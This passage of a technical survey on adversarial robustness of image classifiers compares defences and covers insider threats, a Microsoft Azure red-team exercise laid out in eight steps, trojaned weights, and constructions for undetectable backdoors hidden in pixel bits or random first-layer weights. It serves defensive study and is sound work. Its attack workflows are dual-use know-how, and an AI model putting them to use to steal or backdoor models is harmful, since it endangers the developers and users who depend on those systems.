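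The prototype classifier's measured robustness was also modest. On MNIST, it kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while networks without the penalty fell to almost zero. The MIT group's PGD-trained network had kept 89.3% at the larger budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.194 to fool the prototype classifier, with or without the penalty.

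### Cleaning images with diffusion models

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, is meant to remove small adversarial changes from an image before it is classified. It adds Gaussian noise to mask the changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise over many small steps. Because the model was trained on natural images, its output should be a clean picture of the same object. The noise must be strong enough to mask the changes without erasing the object.

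The method doesn't require retraining the classifier, and the cleaning isn't specific to one norm. However, every prediction requires many passes through a large model, and nothing guarantees that the cleaned picture shows the right class.

DiffPure at first appeared to match or beat adversarial training. It was hard to test because an attacker has to backpropagate through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, and because the noise changes on each run. Early tests used approximate gradients. When later researchers computed better gradients and averaged over the noise, measured robustness fell substantially.

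Kassis and colleagues (2025) found faults in the gradient code behind earlier results. They argued that an attack through the whole system steers the diffusion model itself into producing pictures of the wrong class. They also objected to tests that clean each attacked image only once. If an attacked image fools the system on 10% of runs, an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies helped, but they designed an attack that defeated the vote too.

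Purification and the newer forms of smoothing use almost the same parts: noise, a denoiser and a classifier. Smoothing adds a vote over thousands of noisy copies of the image and a theorem about that vote. For a developer who can run a diffusion model and faces a white-box attacker with a small ℓ2 budget, smoothing is a better use of the model than purification.

### Detectors and secret randomness

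A detector rejects suspicious images instead of classifying them correctly. It can work well against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but a white-box attacker simply adds the detector to the objective. With d(x′) for the detector's suspicion score and τ for the threshold at which it rejects an image, the attacker maximises

L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x′) − τ),

where λ sets the weight on staying undetected. The detector is itself a classifier, with adversarial examples of its own. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017, and the detectors that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020 did no better.

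False alarms limit the usefulness of detectors even when the attacker knows nothing about them. If one image in 10,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary images, it raises about 100 false alarms for every attack.

A developer can defend a classifier by drawing new random values for each image. An attacker with the weights can't predict these values but can average over many draws, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018. Salman and colleagues attacked their own smoothed classifiers this way and found little benefit from averaging over more than 128 draws. Randomness therefore multiplies the attacker's computation by perhaps a hundred, which matters little to someone who has a copy of the model.

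Smoothing still works against this because its guarantee concerns the average over all draws of the noise. The draws still have to be unpredictable, because the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who can read or set the random seed and could therefore attack the particular noisy copies used for a vote.

### When most perturbations fail

All of these defences aim to keep the classifier's answer correct under every permitted perturbation. A weaker goal is probabilistic robustness, the probability that the answer stays correct under a random perturbation drawn from a stated distribution around the image.

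In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train on a spread of adversarial images instead of the single worst one. Their attack produces this spread by adding noise at every step and penalising distance from the original image without imposing a hard limit. Training then gives slightly less weight to the images with the highest loss.

On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network, the method raised probabilistic robustness at the largest perturbation scale tested to 80.62%, from 77.03% with PGD training, but lowered accuracy under a PGD attack from 45.80% to 32.53%. The weighting, which the theory behind the method emphasises, probably contributes little. At the paper's example setting, an image with a loss of 5 gets only 0.5% less weight than one with a loss of 0, and the network trained without the weighting still had a probabilistic robustness of 79.81%.

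A network can score high on this measure and still have no security. The FGSM-trained network in the same study resisted 88.88% of random perturbations at the smallest scale but classified only 0.01% of images correctly under PGD. Zhang and colleagues describe a higher probability as greater "intrinsic security", but this is wrong for any attacker who can search for a perturbation that works. Even an attacker who guesses at random has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent tries if 99.9% of perturbations fail.

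Probabilistic robustness is enough when no one chooses the perturbation, as with sensor noise or transmission errors. It may also be enough against an attacker who has one or two attempts and no information about the model. With wide networks, even users who face only these threats have little reason to give up worst-case robustness. MART, a variant of PGD training, scored 81.93% on probabilistic robustness and 46.83% under PGD, compared with 82.19% and 31.94% for the new method, though MART's clean accuracy was 8 points lower.

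### Matching the defence to the attacker

The table sets out what remains of each defence when the attacker knows everything about it except fresh random draws.

| Defence | Guarantee | Main cost | Result at a stated budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | Attacks during training | 73.71% under AutoAttack, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
| Certified training | Proof for each verified image | Clean accuracy, verification | 35.84% certified, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
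| Lipschitz network (SortNet) | Proof | Clean accuracy, restricted design | 40.39% certified, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | Proof with a 0.1% chance of error | Thousands of passes per image | 56% certified, ImageNet, ℓ2 0.5 |
| Diffusion purification | None | Many passes per image | Early claims not upheld |
| Detection | None | False alarms | Fails against adaptive attacks |

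Against an attacker who has the weights and can change every pixel by up to 8/255, adversarial training is the best choice for most developers, because the alternatives with proven guarantees lose too much accuracy on ordinary images. If the likely changes are closer to 2/255 and a mistake would have serious consequences, certified training is attractive because its proofs hold against any future attack within that limit. Smoothing suits large photographs and small ℓ2 changes, provided the system has time to collect the votes.

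Purification and detection make sense mainly against outsiders who don't know the system uses them. A developer can add them to an adversarially trained network, but should test the whole system with an attack designed for it. The results in the table don't apply if the attacker can rotate the image or cover part of it with a patch.

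## Insiders, leaked models and published weights, 2018 to 2026

White-box tests assume that the attacker has the classifier's weights. Employees often have them, and so does anyone who steals an employee's account, owns a device that contains the model, or downloads published weights. Adversarial training makes a model harder for all of these people to fool, as long as they can only read the weights. It gives little or no protection against someone who can change the training data, the weights or the training code.

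### Who has the weights

Many employees can copy a model without breaking into anything. In an experiment by Bouras and colleagues, the insider took an MNIST classifier from shared storage. Intruders can often reach the same storage. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) lists unpatched software, hardware side channels and phishing emails to employees among their ways in. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reports that attackers combine phishing with adversarial machine learning, and that they tend to steal a model as a step towards evading it.

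Some intrusions take almost no skill. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, kept its source code behind a password, but a configuration error let anyone register an account. A security researcher who got in found production credentials and the keys to cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples. The case appears in *Case Studies Page*, an early list of attacks on machine-learning systems compiled by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

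When a developer puts a classifier in a phone app or a camera, the device's owner has the model too. For *DeepPayload*, Li and colleagues (2021) searched the Google Play store for apps that contained neural networks and extracted the networks with a standard tool. The models were compiled, but the researchers still had full access to them. Developers can avoid this by running the classifier on a server, a mitigation listed in PromptRiskDB, a public database of AI risks. That isn't always practical for a device that must respond quickly or work without a connection.

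Anyone can download published weights, such as those RobustBench distributes for many of the networks on its leaderboard. A developer who fine-tunes one of these networks has a private model, but an attacker can still download the original, which is similar. In 2020, Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, studied a public version of the model behind a new product. It then built a program that kept altering an image, in ways people couldn't see, until the product misclassified it.

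### Reading, altering and training a model

In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) equate an insider threat with a white-box attack from inside the organisation. The insider may know the architecture and the network's intermediate results, add adversarial samples to the training data, and control the inputs and outputs of some layers during training. An outsider can only send inputs to the finished model and see its predictions.

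This definition combines powers that different people may hold. A contractor who labels images can corrupt the training data without seeing the weights. A phone owner can read the weights but is outside the organisation and cannot influence training. Adversarial training helps against only some of these powers.

| What the attacker can do | Who might be able to do it | Does adversarial training help? |
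|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | Employee, intruder, device owner, anyone if weights are public | Yes, against the kinds and sizes of change used in training |
| Alter the training data | Labelling contractor, supplier of images | Only against small changes to correctly labelled images |
| Alter the finished weights | Server administrator, intruder | No |
| Control the training | Engineer, outside company hired to train the model | No, because the attacker decides what the training does |

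The white-box results for PGD training, certified training and smoothing concern the first row. They assume that the developer trained the network honestly and that the network in use is the one the developer tested.

### The Azure exercise

MITRE now keeps its case studies in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that, according to MITRE, draws on real incidents, red-team demonstrations and academic research. One ATLAS record describes how Microsoft's red team set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* reproduces the record, which has eight steps:

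1. The team gathered information about the target model.
2. It entered the network with a valid account.
3. It found the model file and the necessary training data.
4. It copied both out of the network by conventional means.
5. It used them to compute adversarial inputs offline.
6. It reached the production model through an exposed interface for sending requests.
7. It submitted the adversarial inputs to check that they worked on the production system.
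8. It replayed them and achieved its goals.

The exercise shows that a stolen model can lead to a successful attack on a production service. It is weak evidence about how often such attacks would work, because the public record doesn't include a success rate or describe the model and its inputs. MITRE's early list gives no published source for the exercise.

Step 5 was the only step that required white-box methods and the only one that adversarial training could have made harder. It was also the step Microsoft was least likely to detect. MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* notes that an attacker with a copy of the model can prepare and verify attacks offline, where detection is difficult. A defender is more likely to detect the intruder logging in, opening or copying the model file, or sending the first test inputs.

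Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021) reports a similar exercise, possibly the same one. The target was a model that assigned cloud computing requests to physical machines. The team started with valid credentials but didn't copy the model. It found that anyone could read the training data and key parts of the data collection code, and used these to build an approximate replica. It used the replica to work out which requests would make the system overload one machine. It then sent such requests from a different account, and its programs could starve others on the same machine of resources.

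Hyrum Anderson, who presented this exercise for Microsoft, warned that "Internal models are not safe by default". He recommended, among other things, a simple check that the model isn't assigning more work than a machine can handle. For a task with a known physical limit, such a check can stop the harm even if the attacker has fooled the model. Image classifiers seldom have such a clear limit, so they depend more on the model's own robustness.

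### Replacing a leaked model

A developer who discovers a leak can train a new model, but this recovers only part of the lost protection. The MIT group's wide CIFAR-10 network, for example, was 64.2% accurate against attacks computed on a separately trained copy and 50.0% accurate against attacks computed on its own weights.

Shan and colleagues designed a system called Neo to make the replacement differ from the leaked model in a way that exposes the attacker. They add unrelated pictures to the training data and assign a different group of them to each class. One version of a CIFAR-10 classifier might learn to label pictures of stop signs as cats, and the next might learn to label some other traffic sign as cats. The training loss is

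Σ L(x, y) over the ordinary images + λ Σ L(x, l) over the hidden images assigned to each class l,

where λ sets the weight of the hidden images. A generative model supplies these images, so the developer can produce many versions. Ordinary accuracy hardly changes, falling from 92.1% to 91.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet.

An attacker could try to avoid the differences by attacking only the parts of the network that process ordinary images. To prevent this, another term in the training loss mixes the network's internal representations of the ordinary and hidden images.

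The new version runs alongside a filter that contains all the leaked versions. An adversarial example usually has an extremely low loss on the model for which the attacker computed it, and a higher one on a model the attacker has never seen. For an image x that the new version F assigns to class y, the filter computes

Δ(x) = max over leaked versions Fⱼ of [ L(F(x), y) − L(Fⱼ(x), y) ].

An attacked image might get a probability of 99.9% for "truck" from the leaked version and 40% from the new one, which is still enough for the new version to answer "truck". The losses are 0.001 and 0.916, so the difference, Δ, is about 0.92. An ordinary image might get 95% from the leaked version and 93% from the new one, which gives a Δ of about 0.02. The developer sets the threshold using ordinary images, for example so that the filter rejects 5% of them.

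Shan and colleagues prove that such a gap must exist if, near the attacked image, the two models behave like linear classifiers with the same slope and different offsets. Deep networks don't meet this condition exactly, so the main evidence comes from experiments on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, and images of faces and skin lesions.

Without the filter, attacks computed on a single leaked version would have fooled the new version 86.6% of the time on average. With a 5% false alarm rate, the filter caught at least 99.3% of them. After several leaks, the attacker can look for changes that fool all the leaked versions, and these look less unusual. With seven leaked CIFAR-10 versions, the filter's success rate fell to 81%.

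The researchers count a system as recovered while targeted attacks succeed no more than 20% of the time. By this standard, Neo survived an average of 7.1 to 10.9 leaks, depending on the images and the attack. It survived at least 4.1 leaks with no false alarms. A rival method that trained each version on FGSM examples from the other versions survived at most 1.7 leaks, which suggests that adversarial training alone can't make a series of models different enough.

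PGD was harder for Neo to catch than the more powerful Carlini-Wagner attack, because a more thorough search fits the leaked model more closely. An attacker might therefore choose a weaker attack, but most of these transferred poorly and reduced the number of survivable leaks by one or less. Attackers who tried to make the leaked model forget its hidden images did better, cutting the number on CIFAR-10 from 7.1 to 5.4. The claim in the paper's introduction that adaptive attacks typically reduce the number by less than one understates the effect of this attack.

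The definition of recovery is generous too, because an attacker who succeeds 20% of the time can keep trying. Many services also couldn't accept a 5% false alarm rate. Prediction slows with each leak because the filter has to run every leaked version. On CIFAR-10, prediction time rose from 5 to 35 milliseconds per image after seven leaks.

Neo works only if someone notices the leak and the attacker can't get the next version. An employee who still has access to the server will have both the new weights and the new filter. Replacing the model therefore suits a developer who has found and closed off the attacker's access, but it does little against an insider who hasn't been caught.

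### Robust models as a source of transfer attacks

An adversarially trained model can also help people attack other models. For *Defense That Attacks* (2025), researchers trained 36 ImageNet architectures with free adversarial training and obtained ordinarily trained versions of the same architectures for comparison. They computed attacks on eight smaller models, four of them robust, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested whether the attacks transferred to 16 larger models.

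The momentum integrated gradients attack averages the gradient over versions of the picture ranging from almost black to full brightness, then carries over part of each step to the next. The aim is to change the parts of the picture that matter most to the classifier, since other classifiers are likely to depend on them too.

The table gives the target models' average accuracy on the attacked pictures. Lower accuracy means that the attack transferred better.

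| Attack computed on | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust models | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary models | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks made with the robust models worked better against both ordinary and robust targets, and the advantage was much larger against robust ones. The pattern held for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The researchers think it arises because adversarial training leads different networks to learn similar features. That is plausible, since robust networks have to ignore many of the weak patterns on which ordinary networks can differ.

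The figures exaggerate the weakness of adversarial training, because the perturbation budget was four times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. The table also reports final accuracy rather than the drop from clean accuracy, and robust models tend to have lower clean accuracy. The comparison between the two sources is more reliable, because attacks from both were tested on the same targets.

The finding means that a secret robust model is less safe once other robust models are public, because an outsider can download one and compute attacks on it instead of training a substitute. These attacks still lose some strength when transferred, as they did between the MIT group's networks, so keeping weights private has some value. But a test that transfers attacks only from ordinary networks will make a robust model look much safer than it is.

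### Changing the training data

Some changes to training data fall within the reach of adversarial training. Suppose an attacker alters each training picture x by at most ε and leaves the label alone, hoping that the network will learn misleading patterns. The developer sees only the altered picture x̃. Since x is within ε of x̃,

L(x, y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(x̃ + δ, y).

Adversarial training lowers an upper bound on the loss on the original picture. Tao and colleagues (2021) use this argument in *Better Safe Than Sorry* to defend against attackers who alter the training pictures. The argument requires a training attack that comes close to the true maximum loss and a perturbation budget at least as large as the attacker's.

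The argument fails if the attacker can change labels or make large changes. To plant a backdoor, an attacker might add a small white square to some of the training pictures and label them all "truck". The network can learn to associate the square with "truck", and the attacker can then add it to any picture to get that label. A bright square differs from the background by far more than 8/255, so adversarial training doesn't train the network to ignore it.

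Adversarial training may make backdoors more effective, because it makes a network rely more on strong patterns, such as a bright square used as a trigger. Weng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarially trained networks were more vulnerable to backdoors in their experiments. A developer who can't trust the source of the images needs to check the training data as well as use adversarial training.

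### Changing the weights

Robust accuracy describes one set of weights, so it no longer applies once someone changes them. The last layer of a classifier normally adds a constant to each class's score. If an attacker raises the constant for "truck" far enough, the network will label every picture "truck", however the developer trained it.

Users would notice that quickly, so a careful attacker makes changes that affect only chosen inputs. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker with access to a running program can do this by overwriting a few small parts of the model in memory. The model keeps working on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's answer when a trigger is present. The researchers needed only limited access to training data, and they found a way to evade a detector that looks for such triggers while the model runs.

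Changes to a model in memory don't alter the stored file, so checking the file's digital signature when the program starts won't detect them. The developer also has to protect or recheck the memory.

Attackers can also alter a model without changing its original weights. Li and colleagues extracted networks from Android apps and added a small trigger detector beside the classifier, with a rule that replaced the classifier's output whenever the trigger appeared. They identified 54 vulnerable apps, including apps that recognise cash and faces. A real attacker would still have to get users to install the altered app.

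Write access to stored models may be common. Trend Micro, a security company that sells protection against such access, says it found more than 8,000 exposed registries for containers, the packages in which companies often distribute software. It reports that 70% of the registries allowed anyone to write to them and that attackers could have exploited 1,453 AI models. It doesn't claim that attackers altered all of these models, so the figures measure opportunity rather than tampering.

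### Backdoors that tests can't find

A company that lacks the hardware for adversarial training might pay another to do it, then test the delivered model with AutoAttack. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can defeat this kind of test. The delivered model looks robust, but the trainer can turn almost any input into an adversarial example with a small change.

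Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify with a public key. The trainer starts from an honest, robust classifier h and delivers a modified one:

h̃(x) = the trainer's chosen answer if x contains a valid signature, and h(x) otherwise.

Even a CIFAR-10 picture, which has only 3,072 values, has room for a hidden digital signature. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, so the trainer can write it into the last bits of 512 values after signing the rest of the picture. Changing the last bit of a value moves it by only 1/255 of its range, which no one will see. An honest user's picture will practically never contain a valid signature by chance.

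A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find any difference between h and h̃. PGD doesn't help, because the signature check has no gradient to follow, and random search would take far too long. Running AutoAttack on h̃ would therefore give the robust accuracy of h, even though the trainer could fool h̃ on almost every picture. Seeing one of the trainer's adversarial examples wouldn't help anyone else make new ones.

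This construction assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe. But someone who can inspect the model could find the backdoor, because the signature check would be visible in the network's structure.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to models whose first layer has random weights that training never changes. The dishonest trainer draws those weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for random Fourier features, an older method that applies cosine functions to random combinations of the inputs, and give a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of random ReLUs.

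Nobody has proved the same for a deep network trained in the usual way. For the classifiers in the robustness records, the theorem therefore shows that testing through queries isn't enough to find a backdoor, but not whether thoroughly inspecting the weights could find one.

Certificates from certified training or smoothing remain valid despite this result. If a correct verifier proves that no change within ε alters the answer for a picture, then no backdoor works within ε of that picture, whoever trained the network. The theorem does limit how often verification can succeed. An efficient verifier must fail on both honestly trained and backdoored models of the kind in the second construction, because if it could certify the honestly trained ones, its failure on the backdoored ones would reveal the backdoor.

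Smoothing can also disrupt a backdoor, because noise destroys a signature hidden in the last digits of the pixel values. The buyer has to add the noise and count the votes, since a dishonest trainer could fake both. Further training is less dependable, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can build a backdoor that survives later gradient updates.

### What real attackers do

All of this may seem remote from the attacks that companies face. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that abundant evidence from practice shows attackers using simple tactics. In one of their case studies, phishing websites got past an image-based detector through changes such as cropping, masking or blurring. Anderson had presented Microsoft's cloud exercise in early 2021, so the argument comes partly from someone who has seen a more technical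 attack work.

Other records in ATLAS fit the same pattern. A man in the United States wore the same wig in the photographs on forged driving licences and in the selfies that an identity service compared with them. He received at least $3.4 million in unemployment payments. In another case, attackers turned still photographs of victims into videos and fed them to a face recognition system through a fake camera app. Neither attack needed the model's weights or kept its changes within a small perturbation budget.

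Microsoft reported that 25 of 28 organisations surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) cites what is apparently the same survey, in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. It concludes that most companies would do better to improve the security of the systems around the model first.

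In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Kathrin Grosse and colleagues compared the assumptions behind six widely studied attacks with the answers of 271 practitioners. They found that each of the assumed attackers was realistic for some systems, but that research often gave attackers more information than they would usually have.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) draws on a study with full access to deployed systems that had millions of users. It concludes that defences built into the model had not substantially improved security in practice, because real deployments often violate their assumptions. For example, rotated, cropped and covered images defeat ℓ∞-trained networks.

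This evidence is a good reason not to make adversarial training a company's first security measure, but a weaker reason to skip white-box testing. Attackers use simple methods while those work, and may switch to others once a defender blocks them. Investigators are also more likely to catch someone wearing a wig than someone who copied a model and prepared an attack offline, so the known cases probably underrepresent technical attacks. AI agents can already run some published attacks, which lowers the skill required.

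Testing also takes much less computation than adversarial training. The developer already has the weights, and running AutoAttack on a standard classifier takes little work. The developer can use the result to estimate how much damage a leak could do and help decide how much to spend on preventing one. A developer whose model falls to 0% accuracy under attack has more reason to restrict access than one whose model keeps 70%.

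### Dividing the work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology updated *NIST AI 100-2*, its guide to attacks on machine learning, in 2025. The guide treats control of the training data, control of the model and the ability to send queries as different capabilities, and considers the attacker's knowledge separately. It lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as defences against evasion. For undetectable backdoors, it suggests that the only prevention may be to restrict and monitor access to a model throughout its life, and to vet components from outside suppliers.

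Published guidance describes how to control access to weights. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends isolating the storage that holds the weights and hardening every interface that can reach them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, recommends keeping fewer copies, authorising fewer people to use them and setting up a programme against insider threats. RAND wrote mainly about the theft of the most advanced AI models by capable attackers, including states, but the same measures would have interrupted the Azure exercise at steps 2 to 4.

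Access control can stop an attack before it starts and, unlike adversarial training, it addresses altered weights and dishonest training. It loses most of its value once the weights are leaked or published, because nobody can take back a copy. Adversarial training doesn't prevent leaks, but a leaked model stays as robust as it was.

A classifier on a well-guarded server therefore needs access control first, with adversarial training as a backup if a wrong answer would have serious consequences. If the classifier is inside a consumer device or its weights are published, the developer has to assume a white-box attacker from the start, so adversarial training or a certified method has to provide most of the protection against small changes. In both cases, developers should keep a signed copy of the weights they tested and confirm that the deployed model matches it, because the robustness score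 they measured doesn't apply to a replacement model.
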